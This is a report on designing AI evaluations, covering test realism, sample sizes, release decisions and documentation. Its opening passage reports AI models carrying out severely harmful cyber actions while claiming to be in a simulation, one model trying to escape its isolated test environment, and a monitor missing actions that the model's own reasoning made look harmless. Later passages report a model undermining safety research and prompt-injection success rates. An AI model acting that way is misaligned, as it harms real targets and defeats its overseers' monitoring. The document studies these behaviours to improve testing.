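Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal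 research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but continued in most replays.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't predict how often such harm would occur in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the two newer models did serious harm only when their reasoning correctly described the situation as simulated. Results also depended heavily on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did serious harm in 27% of those runs, but in a different set of tasks it tried to escape its isolated test environment in 70%, more than any other model.

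The first lesson for test design is to vary the signs that a prompt is a test while keeping the task the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble real use and adding control versions. A control might change just as much of the text but keep the signs of a test. Without it, a tester can't tell whether behaviour changed because the test became less obvious or because the wording changed.

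Tests also need situations in which the right action is to stop. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added such exercises. Since one model responded to evidence about permission and another barely responded to evidence about reality, testers should vary the two kinds of evidence separately.

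The scoring should not depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning about a simulation made them look harmless. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Testers also have to check that the environment is isolated before they start, because a sentence in the instructions is no substitute for cutting the connection.

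### Which conditions to vary first

Every language named in an intended-use statement needs testing, whatever the average effect of language, so the ranking below leaves language out. Testers have limited time for the other conditions, which are ranked by how good the evidence is and how large the effects still are in recent models. This order is a default, and the stakes can override it. For an agent with access to real systems, test realism should come first, because one harmful action may do more damage than many wrong answers.

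| Order | Condition | Strength of the evidence | Effect in newer models | Uses for which it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of the exchange | Strong: several experiments, large losses | Usually smaller, but still there | Chat assistants, database queries, software commands |
| 2 | Real users | Strong for health: one large randomized study | Unknown | Advice to the public, especially on health |
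| 3 | Typing errors and layout | Strong: many studies | Layout matters much less; errors still cost several points | Services that receive typed messages; comparisons between models |
| 4 | Test realism | Strong that models recognize tests, mixed on what follows | Recognition is improving; recent Claude models do less harm in simulations | Safety tests, and agents that can act on real systems |
| 5 | Safeguards, tools and agent software | Moderate: clear effects, but few cases | Varies, and an update can make things worse | Agents, products with filters, downloadable models |
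| 6 | Reasoning effort | Weak to moderate | Varies by model | Difficult tasks, and tasks with checks a model could exploit |
| 7 | Neat paraphrases | Good evidence that the effect is usually small | Close to zero for some models, several points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | Close comparisons between models |

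## How to plan tests for a stated use and decide on release

A developer that knows which conditions matter still has to decide how many cases to run and what results would justify a release. It should make both decisions before testing, because afterwards it can usually find a standard that its model meets. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes a four-stage way to build a custom assessment from an organization's own objectives. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organization first states those objectives, then works out what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means.

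For a stated use, working in that order gives seven steps:

1. Turn the use into a claim that a test could disprove.
2. Define a failure.
3. Set a tolerable failure rate.
4. Choose the conditions to vary.
5. Work out how many cases to run.
6. Read the results for each group separately.
7. Decide whether to release the model, and on what terms.

The benefits office, where a model drafts replies and a caseworker reads each one, can illustrate all seven. The figures in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

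### Turning the use into a claim

"The model drafts replies to questions about benefits" describes a use, but no test result could contradict it. A testable version might be: "In each of the five languages, fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and at least 95% are usable after light editing."

This claim needs definitions of a serious error and an unusable draft. A serious error could be a wrong rule, deadline or amount that might cost a household money, or a statement that someone qualifies for a benefit, which the model is not supposed to decide. A draft is unusable if it misses the question or needs rewriting. To check the definitions, two caseworkers can separately mark the same 50 drafts. If one treats a missing deadline as serious and the other doesn't, the failure rate will depend on who does the marking, so the definition needs to specify whether a missing deadline counts.

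The office should base the tolerable rate of serious errors in drafts on the rate it can accept in the replies it sends. Suppose it sends 10,000 replies a month and decides to accept at most 20 with a serious error, or 0.2%. If caseworkers catch four out of five serious errors, up to 1% of drafts can contain one. If they catch only half, the limit falls to 0.4%. The office can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in some drafts.

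It should also find out how often caseworkers make serious errors without the model. If 3% of their own letters contain one, a model that misses the 0.2% target may still be an improvement.

CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, object to fixing a tolerance too early. In comments on NIST's draft guidance about misuse, they argue that the tolerance should depend on what the model turns out to do, how well the safeguards work and what benefits the model brings. They also want developers to document how they weighed these factors. A developer can meet this objection by setting a provisional tolerance before the tests and recording its reasons for any change. It has a good reason to change the tolerance if it discovers that caseworkers catch fewer errors than expected, but not if the model's score is merely disappointing.

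### Choosing the conditions

The conditions come from the intended-use statement and from evidence about what changes a model's results. For the benefits model, the developer might choose these:

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Housing benefit, child benefit, disability benefit, more than one benefit | 4 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese | 5 |
| Length of correspondence | One, three or six messages | 3 |
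| Document lookup | On, off | 2 |
| Wording | Formal, informal with typing errors | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 240 combinations. The tests include cases with lookup turned off because the search tool will sometimes fail, and the developer needs to know whether the model then invents a rule. Requests outside the stated use, such as appeals, need a separate set of cases.

Within each combination, the best cases are a random sample of real letters with personal details removed. The cases also need to be roughly independent. Thirty letters, each reworded ten ways, make 300 prompts, but the developer learns much less from them than from 300 different letters.

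### How many cases to run

Suppose the model makes a serious error with probability p on each case. It gets through one case without an error with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants a clean result to be unlikely if the true rate is p or worse. With 95% confidence, that means:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

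n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the developer needs 299 cases without a failure. If the tolerable rate is 0.4%, the number rises to 748. A quick approximation is 3/p.

*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on AI graders, uses the same formula to decide whether a claim is worth testing. It marks a claim "unsupported" when even a perfect result on the available cases could not establish it. With 50 cases, for example, a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 6%.

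If the developer wants to allow for failures, it needs a larger test, with 473 cases for at most one failure or 628 for at most two. It has to choose a plan before testing, because starting with 299 cases and adding more whenever one fails gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

It is also hard for a good model to complete 299 cases without an error. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would make at least one error in 78% of such tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of certifying software agents, notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

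Running 299 cases for each of the 240 combinations takes 71,760 cases. At six minutes per draft, a caseworker would need about 7,200 hours to mark them, or roughly four years. Even then, if every combination had a true error rate of exactly 1%, about 12 of the 240 would pass with no errors by chance. To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%, the developer would need 844 cases per combination, or 202,560 in total.

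An AI grader can reduce the marking, but any serious errors it misses increase the number of test cases needed. If it misses a third of them, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.67%, so the developer needs 448 clean cases instead of 299. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

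*Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a large set of cases graded by AI with a small set graded by people, and adjusts the pass threshold to allow for the AI's errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a free tool that developers without a statistician can use to calculate the uncertainty in small evaluations of this kind.

### Testing pairs of conditions

Software testers also face more combinations than they can test, so they often choose a small set in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. Such a set is called a covering array. The benefits model needs at least 20 combinations to cover the 4 × 5 pairs of topic and language, and 20 are enough to cover all the other pairs too. At 299 cases each, they require 5,980 cases, about a twelfth of the full number.

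The method works well for ordinary software because few bugs need many conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains that, in studies the agency ran between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, a pair of values triggered another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. Testing every pair would therefore have missed about 30% of that server's failures, except where a test happened to include the right combination.

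In the 20-combination plan, each pair of topic and language appears in only one combination. Vietnamese questions about disability benefit, for instance, might appear only as single formal messages with lookup on, leaving the other 11 versions untested. If the model invents rules for these questions only when lookup is off, it could pass every test. Covering every group of three conditions would take at least 60 combinations, or 17,940 cases.

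There is also evidence that testing only pairs misses a good deal in AI models. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs, changing both the picture and the wording, for example by blurring the photograph and mistyping the question. It applied five kinds of change to each, at four strengths, and ran all 400 joint conditions for every question.

For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed under every separate change failed under at least one combination of changes. A 25-test plan covering pairs of changes found only 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and testing the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail first found about 80%.

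These figures make the problem look worse than a typical user would find it, because a question counts as vulnerable if it fails once in 400 conditions. Fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on those questions failed. The models are also fairly small. But learning from other models' failures is still useful in practice. The benefits office could keep the 20 combinations and add cases wherever an earlier model failed or a mistake would do most harm.

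The office could also ask for fewer guarantees. It needs one for each language, but probably not a separate one for each of the 240 combinations. A random sample of 299 letters in each language takes 1,495 cases. To keep the chance of a false pass in at least one of the five languages below 5%, the office needs 459 letters per language, or 2,295 cases. Each guarantee would then cover the usual mix of letters in that language, so the model could still handle a rare topic badly.

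The test cases have to reflect the mix of situations that occur in use. If a developer already has results from a different mix, it can reweight them by how often each situation occurs in use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes, but this doesn't help with situations the tests left out.

### Checking that the test measures the claim

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The test must have enough cases, its inputs must represent those the model will receive, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model, not just that it learned to pass that test. Sample-size calculations address only the first requirement, so a test of the wrong task is still the wrong evidence even if it has many cases.

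It is unclear whether many published benchmarks meet the other two requirements. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, about 53% came with evidence of their validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

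The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without academic publication. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the sample that two people reviewed. The exact percentages therefore matter less than how common the weaknesses were.

Test questions from a convenient source can give misleading results. In one of the review's examples, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by testing the model on the frequently asked questions on its website. These are short and tidy, and each concerns a single rule, whereas a real letter may describe a divorce, a new job and a missed payment before reaching the question. The model may also have seen the website's answers during training.

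A multiple-choice test of benefit rules would have a different weakness, since it would measure knowledge of the rules but not the ability to write a clear letter. The office can check a test's validity by having caseworkers edit a few hundred drafts without seeing the scores. If drafts that passed need as many corrections as drafts that failed, the test isn't measuring usefulness.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) presents HELM, an early attempt at Stanford to plan test coverage systematically. The team first described the space of possible tests, then chose part of it and listed what was missing. They paired 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, with seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.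 They measured 98 of the 112 resulting pairs.

HELM applied several measures to each task, which exposed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. On a test of questions about stories, one large model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6%, the third-best result. Its score fell to 38.9% when the HELM team introduced small changes such as typing errors. HELM also made models easier to compare. Earlier evaluations had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%.

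The models HELM evaluated are long out of date, and all its core scenarios were in English. A benefits office with Polish and Arabic correspondence could copy HELM's grid but would need its own test cases. The rows could list its topics and languages, and the columns its measures, such as serious errors, usable drafts and requests the model should have declined, so that empty cells show what nobody has tested.

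Current American guidance follows a similar sequence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 with three parts: set objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, then analyze and report the results. NIST says automated benchmarks are useful when time, expertise or resources are short but can't meet every objective. For the benefits model, they could compare candidate models with little effort before caseworkers spend time on the best one.

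Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent a model from learning them in advance. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The office could similarly withhold a few hundred marked letters from the developer.

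### Reading the results by language

Suppose caseworkers mark 200 drafts in each language as usable or unusable. The bar is 95%.

| Language | Share of letters | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 98.5% | 95.7–99.5% |
| Spanish | 20% | 97.5% | 94.3–98.9% |
| Polish | 10% | 96% | 92.3–98.0% |
| Arabic | 5% | 94% | 89.8–96.5% |
| Vietnamese | 5% | 82% | 76.1–86.7% |

The pass rates average 97% when weighted by share of letters. A developer that reported only this figure could truthfully say that the model meets the threshold, although two of the five languages fall below it. Languages with few letters hardly affect the average. If the Vietnamese pass rate dropped to 50%, the average would still be 95.4%.

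Out of 10,000 letters a month, 6,000 are in English and 500 are in Vietnamese. At these pass rates, each group gets about 90 unusable drafts a month, so an English speaker has a 1 in 67 chance of getting one, while a Vietnamese speaker's chance is more than 1 in 6.

The two languages below the 95% bar call for different responses. The whole Vietnamese interval is far below the bar, so more testing is very unlikely to show that Vietnamese meets it. The Arabic result is inconclusive because its interval runs from about 90% to 96.5%, so the true rate could be above the bar or well below it.

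Spanish and Polish scored above the bar, but their intervals extend below it. If the pass rates held steady, Spanish would need about 300 cases in total to clear the bar with confidence. Polish and Arabic are only one point from the bar, so they would need about 1,850 cases each.

Whether a developer should demand that much depends on how much harm a failure would do. An unusable draft wastes some of a caseworker's time, so a score above 95% may be good enough even if the interval extends below 95%. A serious error can cost a family its rent money, so the developer should require the results to rule out the unacceptable rate. It needs to choose the standard for each kind of failure before it sees the scores.

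Splitting the results further soon produces groups too small to interpret. With 50 Arabic drafts on each topic, a pass rate of 94% would have a confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. One or two of 20 combinations of language and topic may also look bad by chance. If a small group has a poor result, it is sensible to test that group again with new letters.

Statistical models that analyze all the results together can give more precise estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends one family of them, generalized linear mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. They require more assumptions than a simple average, so the developer has to check and disclose those assumptions.

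### Deciding on release

Passing or failing the whole model would waste much of what the tests found. A developer has at least five options:

| Decision | When it fits | Benefits example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as stated | Every group meets the standard | All five languages pass | The evidence covers only conditions like those tested |
| Narrow the statement | One part clearly fails and the product can keep it out | Remove Vietnamese | Some people lose the service |
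| Add safeguards | The failures follow a pattern | Stop drafting when document lookup fails | The changed product needs new tests |
| Limit access | The evidence is unclear and careful use can supply more | Let a few trained caseworkers use Arabic drafts | Selected users may do better than ordinary ones |
| Hold back | Serious failures are too common and no narrower release avoids them | Wrong payment amounts in every language, with no pattern | People wait longer for any benefit |

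If the model passed the serious-error test in every language except Vietnamese, the developer could release it for English, Spanish and Polish, remove Vietnamese from the intended-use statement, and have the product send Vietnamese letters straight to a caseworker. If the product still drafted replies to those letters, the shorter statement would protect the developer but not the people who write in Vietnamese.

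Arabic suits a limited trial. A few caseworkers who read the language could check each draft closely and mark it. The office receives about 500 Arabic letters a month, so it would collect the remaining 1,650 cases in a little over three months. Marking every draft is slower than ordinary use, but the caseworkers have to read the letters anyway. The developer should set an end date and a stopping rule in advance, such as ending the trial after two serious errors. Otherwise the trial can turn into a full release without anyone deciding on it.

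Excluding Vietnamese could also disadvantage Vietnamese speakers, who might wait a week for a reply while English speakers get one in a day. The original service treated both groups equally. An 82% pass rate may also be better than what the office achieves without the model, if it has only one overworked Vietnamese-speaking caseworker. The office should therefore compare the model's Vietnamese drafts with its current Vietnamese letters before it drops the language, and use some of the time the model saves to answer Vietnamese letters faster.

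Safeguards are the most attractive option when failures share a cause that software can detect. If most serious errors occur when the search tool is off, the product can stop drafting replies until the tool works again. The developer then has to rerun the affected tests, because a safeguard can introduce new failures. For example, a filter that blocks drafts mentioning payment amounts would also block a harmless reply about when a payment arrives if it included the amount.

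Withholding a model is reasonable when a narrower release would be no safer. A developer's staff have more reason to avoid this option than any other, since they may have spent a year on the product. CDT and Data & Society point out that insiders face strong incentives to interpret unclear results as low risk, even when they mean well. They recommend that developers consult outside experts and people from the communities most at risk. Here, an outside benefits adviser and some Arabic-speaking claimants could read the disputed drafts before the developer decides how serious the errors are.

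### Uses that nobody can list

This procedure works for the benefits model because its statement has clear limits. A general chatbot has no such limits, and Liang and colleagues accept that nobody can consider every scenario or measure. NIST similarly notes in its outline for a standard on AI testing that some characteristics are testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice.

A developer doesn't need a complete list of uses, however, to estimate how often a model fails. It can take a random sample of real conversations. If experts review 299 conversations and find no serious error, the error rate across that mix of uses is probably below 1%. A new model has no conversations yet, but its developer can replay requests made to an earlier model, where users have agreed to this, or start with a limited release.

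A random sample tells the developer little about rare uses. A use that makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 299. Questions about leaving a violent partner might be that rare, and a bad answer could be fatal. The developer should identify rare, high-stakes uses like this and sample each one separately. It can't identify dangers that nobody has thought of, and the mix of uses changes over time, so it also needs to keep sampling after release.

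The objection is strongest for harms that are both very rare and catastrophic. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without harm, and even that rate would mean ten disasters in a million uses. A clean result from a smaller test shows little. Kaur considers a model that produces harmful output on either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts without harm, the odds that it has the higher rate fall only to 77% of what they were.

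Tests designed to tell dangerous models from safe ones can provide much more evidence per attempt than ordinary prompts. If an expert attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to one-ninth of what they were. In Kaur's example, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get the same evidence. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real rates for most attacks. To estimate them, testers would have to try the attack on models they already know to be safe or dangerous. Until then, a developer worried about such harms has more reason to rely on safeguards and limited access than on a larger set of ordinary prompts.

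## What to record in model cards, system cards and evaluation reports

Once a developer has decided to release a model, it should record which uses it approved, which tests support them, how the model performed and what remains uncertain. Buyers and regulators need to find all of this in one place, but developers spread it over as many as six kinds of document, none of which has a standard field that connects a stated use to its test.

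### Six documents, field by field

| Document | Intended uses | Exclusions | Test conditions | Results | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2018 template) | Yes, with users | Yes, out-of-scope uses | Yes, including relevant factors left untested | Yes, broken down by factor | Yes, as caveats |
| System card | No agreed field | Often left to the usage policy | Yes, in varying detail | Yes, especially for safety | Usually spread through the test chapters |
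| Usage policy | No | Yes, forbidden uses | No | No | No |
| Transparency report (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes | General restrictions | No | Catastrophic-risk summaries, from large developers only | No |
| EU documentation form | Yes, or restricted uses instead | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evaluation card | No, though one version gives the benchmark's own purpose | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly those of the benchmark |

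Only the 2018 model card covers all five fields. A developer can still fill in every field while listing "drafting contracts" under intended uses and reporting a general-knowledge score under results. Readers must then notice for themselves that the score has little to do with drafting contracts.

The six documents also lack a standard place to report the error rate after human review. A developer may recommend a model only for drafts that a person will check, but the published scores nearly always measure the unchecked output.

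### What current developers state and test

This comparison is fairly easy for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes six uses and reports scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Stated use | Closest test on the page | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, including large and loosely defined problems | FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%) and FrontierSWE v2 (69.9%) | Direct |
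| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (74.6%) | Direct |
| Agents that work for days and direct hundreds of others | Tests of web search, computer use and business workflows | Partial: none named for directing other agents |
| Design for 3D, hardware and motion | RoboDojo Sim, a robotics simulation (64.9%) | Partial: none named for designing objects |
| Data analysis and machine learning | Chartography, a test of reading charts (73.4%) | Weak: reading a chart is a small part of the job |
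| Financial analysis | Two tests of general knowledge work | Weak: no test specific to finance |

Two of the six uses therefore have a direct test, two have a partial one and two have only a loosely related one. Another reader might rate the coverage more generously, since broad tests of office work may well include some financial tasks. Even so, a bank can't tell from these scores how good the model's forecasts are.

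The scores need careful reading for two other reasons. Three of the 14 benchmarks, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, have results only for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to vetted organizations. Most of the other scores come from the highest effort setting, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

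Anthropic's system cards contain many more tests but no clearer statement of use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, has more than 200 pages, about 40 of them on capabilities. It has no heading for intended uses and refers readers to the company's usage policy for prohibited and high-risk uses. The newer card probably has the same gap, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between that card's introduction and those of earlier cards.

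Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries as an alternative to its 200-page documents. The "Acceptable Uses" field in the summaries for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 contains only a pointer to the usage policy. Anthropic does recommend Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as summarization and browser use, but it does so under "Model description".

The same summary includes a result that anyone planning to use Haiku 5.5 in a browser should see. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email for an agent to obey. In tests without Anthropic's extra protections, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time when the model was coding and 24.4% of the time when it was operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic discloses this weakness, but in a different part of the summary from the recommended use, so readers have to connect the two themselves.

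OpenAI's descriptions are broader still. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company offers Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. These phrases help customers choose between the two models but don't rule out any use. A lawyer's hardest project would need different tests from a chemist's.

The company was more specific about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's developer guide, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's strengths as computer use, browsing, software engineering, science and professional work. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deal mainly with safety, health, factual errors and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Some of their headings name tests of how honestly or safely the model behaves in those five areas, such as whether it deceives users about code, but none names a test of how well it performs in them.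 The guide links to a separate launch page for performance results. A software company would have to read all three documents to learn what OpenAI recommends using the model for, how well it does those tasks and what can go wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test at least one use that their product descriptions leave out. The GPT-6 Astra card has a chapter on health, and Anthropic ran two health benchmarks on Fable 5.1, but health is not among the five strengths OpenAI lists or the six uses Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2. The companies presumably expect medical questions anyway. That is a good reason to test health, and also to list it as an expected use with the results beside it.

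Dhar and colleagues tried to reconstruct what Google and the Chinese company Alibaba had tested from the companies' published documents. They examined two older models, so both companies may have improved since. Google's documents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024, gave 13 benchmark scores covering all four kinds of input the model accepts: text, images, video and audio. The researchers could not establish the scoring measure for any of them. Google also listed languages the model was "trained to work on" without saying which it had tested.

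Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base in April 2025. Its release material described abilities in creative writing, role-play, long conversations, following instructions and reasoning. Only following instructions and reasoning had a recognizable counterpart among the 11 benchmarks that Dhar and colleagues found. Alibaba reported training the model on 119 languages, while the benchmarks covered 63. The researchers found no safety tests for the model. The release blog for Gemini 2.0 Flash described a risk review but gave no concrete safety findings.

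### What larger studies found

In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, so documentation may benefit developers as well as readers. Most models on the site come from individuals and small groups, so these cards are weak evidence of how large companies document their models.

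*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about topics from training data to the effects of their models. The team asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information itself for six companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Some of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But six companies that the index had scored before also scored lower, including Meta, whose score fell 29 points to about half its previous level, and Mistral, whose score fell 37 points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into its response.

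Companies were more open about testing than about some other areas. They usually published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but gave few details of how they ran them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

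The most detailed figures on individual test results come from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, each included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, it required only the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For agents, it also required the software used to run the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

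At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Every agent result lacked the plan and limits. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark in the collection with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. The collection draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions, so it might miss a setting that a developer mentions only in an appendix. A reader who starts from the leaderboard won't see that setting either, but could find it with effort.

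Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This comparison did not account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the differences, especially on short tests. Different prompts or answer limits may explain others, but readers can check this only if both evaluators publish their settings.

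Better records would not make every result reproducible. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results. These depended on Anthropic's internal software, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public cannot use. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic gave more information than either company about competing models and test material in its training data.

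They also criticized how the card presented bad news. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this result under a reassuring headline. A card can therefore include every important result and still mislead a hurried reader. Putting each limit next to the claim it qualifies would make this less likely.

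### Two proposals for evaluation cards

Researchers have proposed two kinds of evaluation card with confusingly similar names. Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards (2025) are short summaries of how a developer tested one model. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards (2026) are an online service that assembles records of many models from existing sources.

Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards after reviewing 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports. An EvalCard lists the languages and the kinds of input and output tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the measure, the score and how the tester prompted the model. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have their own sections. Ordinary model cards have no procedure for challenging a published result. Dhar and colleagues ask developers to provide one, name the team responsible for answering and set deadlines for the answer.

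When the researchers filled in a card for OLMo 2, an open model, they found that its developers had reported safety as a single average of 80.6 over six sets of questions. Five scores of 90 and one just under 34 would give the same average. Someone choosing a model for a school would want to know whether any low score concerned bias or dangerous instructions. The researchers describe their format as preliminary and have not yet tested whether people find it useful.

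The 2026 cards address a different problem: a short claim can hide several choices. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" through five levels: the MATH family of tests, the collection published by the company Artificial Analysis, a 500-question version called MATH-500, its advanced part, and accuracy as the measure. Another score labelled "MATH" might come from entirely different questions.

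Their service marks each result with four signals: whether the basic settings are available, how much of the wider documentation exists, who reported the score and whether other reports agree with it. Researchers can see the missing settings by name. Other readers can see, in plain language, that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The service gives no grades, so readers decide how much a gap matters.

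The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 fields filled in, or about three, partly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching document describing what they measure and where they fall short. The field for a link to a test plan registered in advance was empty for every benchmark. Such a plan would let readers check whether a developer chose its pass mark before seeing the scores.

Neither proposal has a field for the model's intended use. The 2026 cards include an "Intended for" entry, but it describes the benchmark. If a benchmark is intended for comparing models on school mathematics, a tutoring company still has to work out whether a good score means the model can explain fractions to a ten-year-old.

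### The minimum record of one test

Another person can interpret a test result if the record contains eight things:

1. **Claim:** the stated use, and what the test was meant to show about it.
2. **Model:** the exact version, with any safeguards, hidden instructions and tools.
3. **Material:** where the cases came from, how many there were, in which languages, and whether the model might have seen them in training.
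4. **Settings:** the prompt format, temperature, answer limit and reasoning effort, plus the software, plan and limits for an agent.
5. **Scoring:** what counted as a pass, and who or what judged the answers.
6. **Result:** the score for each group that matters, its uncertainty and the pass mark.
7. **Source:** who ran the test, when, and whether they work for the developer.
8. **Limit:** the failures found and the conditions to which the result doesn't apply.

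A developer can provide all this without publishing every question. If the questions must stay secret, a few examples and a description of how the developer chose the rest are usually enough.

Anthropic's summary of an election test for Haiku 5.5 already contains much of this record. The company wrote 600 standalone requests based on patterns in real use, half of them harmful, such as requests for false information about how to vote, and half legitimate. It ran them through its API without added instructions and on its website with the usual ones. The model handled all 300 harmful requests safely in both settings and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300. If the harmful requests are independent and typical, this result makes a failure rate above about 1% unlikely.

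The summary leaves out the languages, the temperature and who judged the answers, so readers have to look for them in the full system card. It also covers a second test, in which a simulated user spent several messages trying to get the model to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations through the API, but the summary omits how many there were, which readers need to judge how precise that figure is. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 94.6% if 99 of 100 conversations went well, and 98.2% if 990 of 1,000 did.

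Records also need to show what has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log. If a company corrects a result or adds a test after release without logging it, a customer who relied on the first version may never learn about the change.

### Cards written by language models

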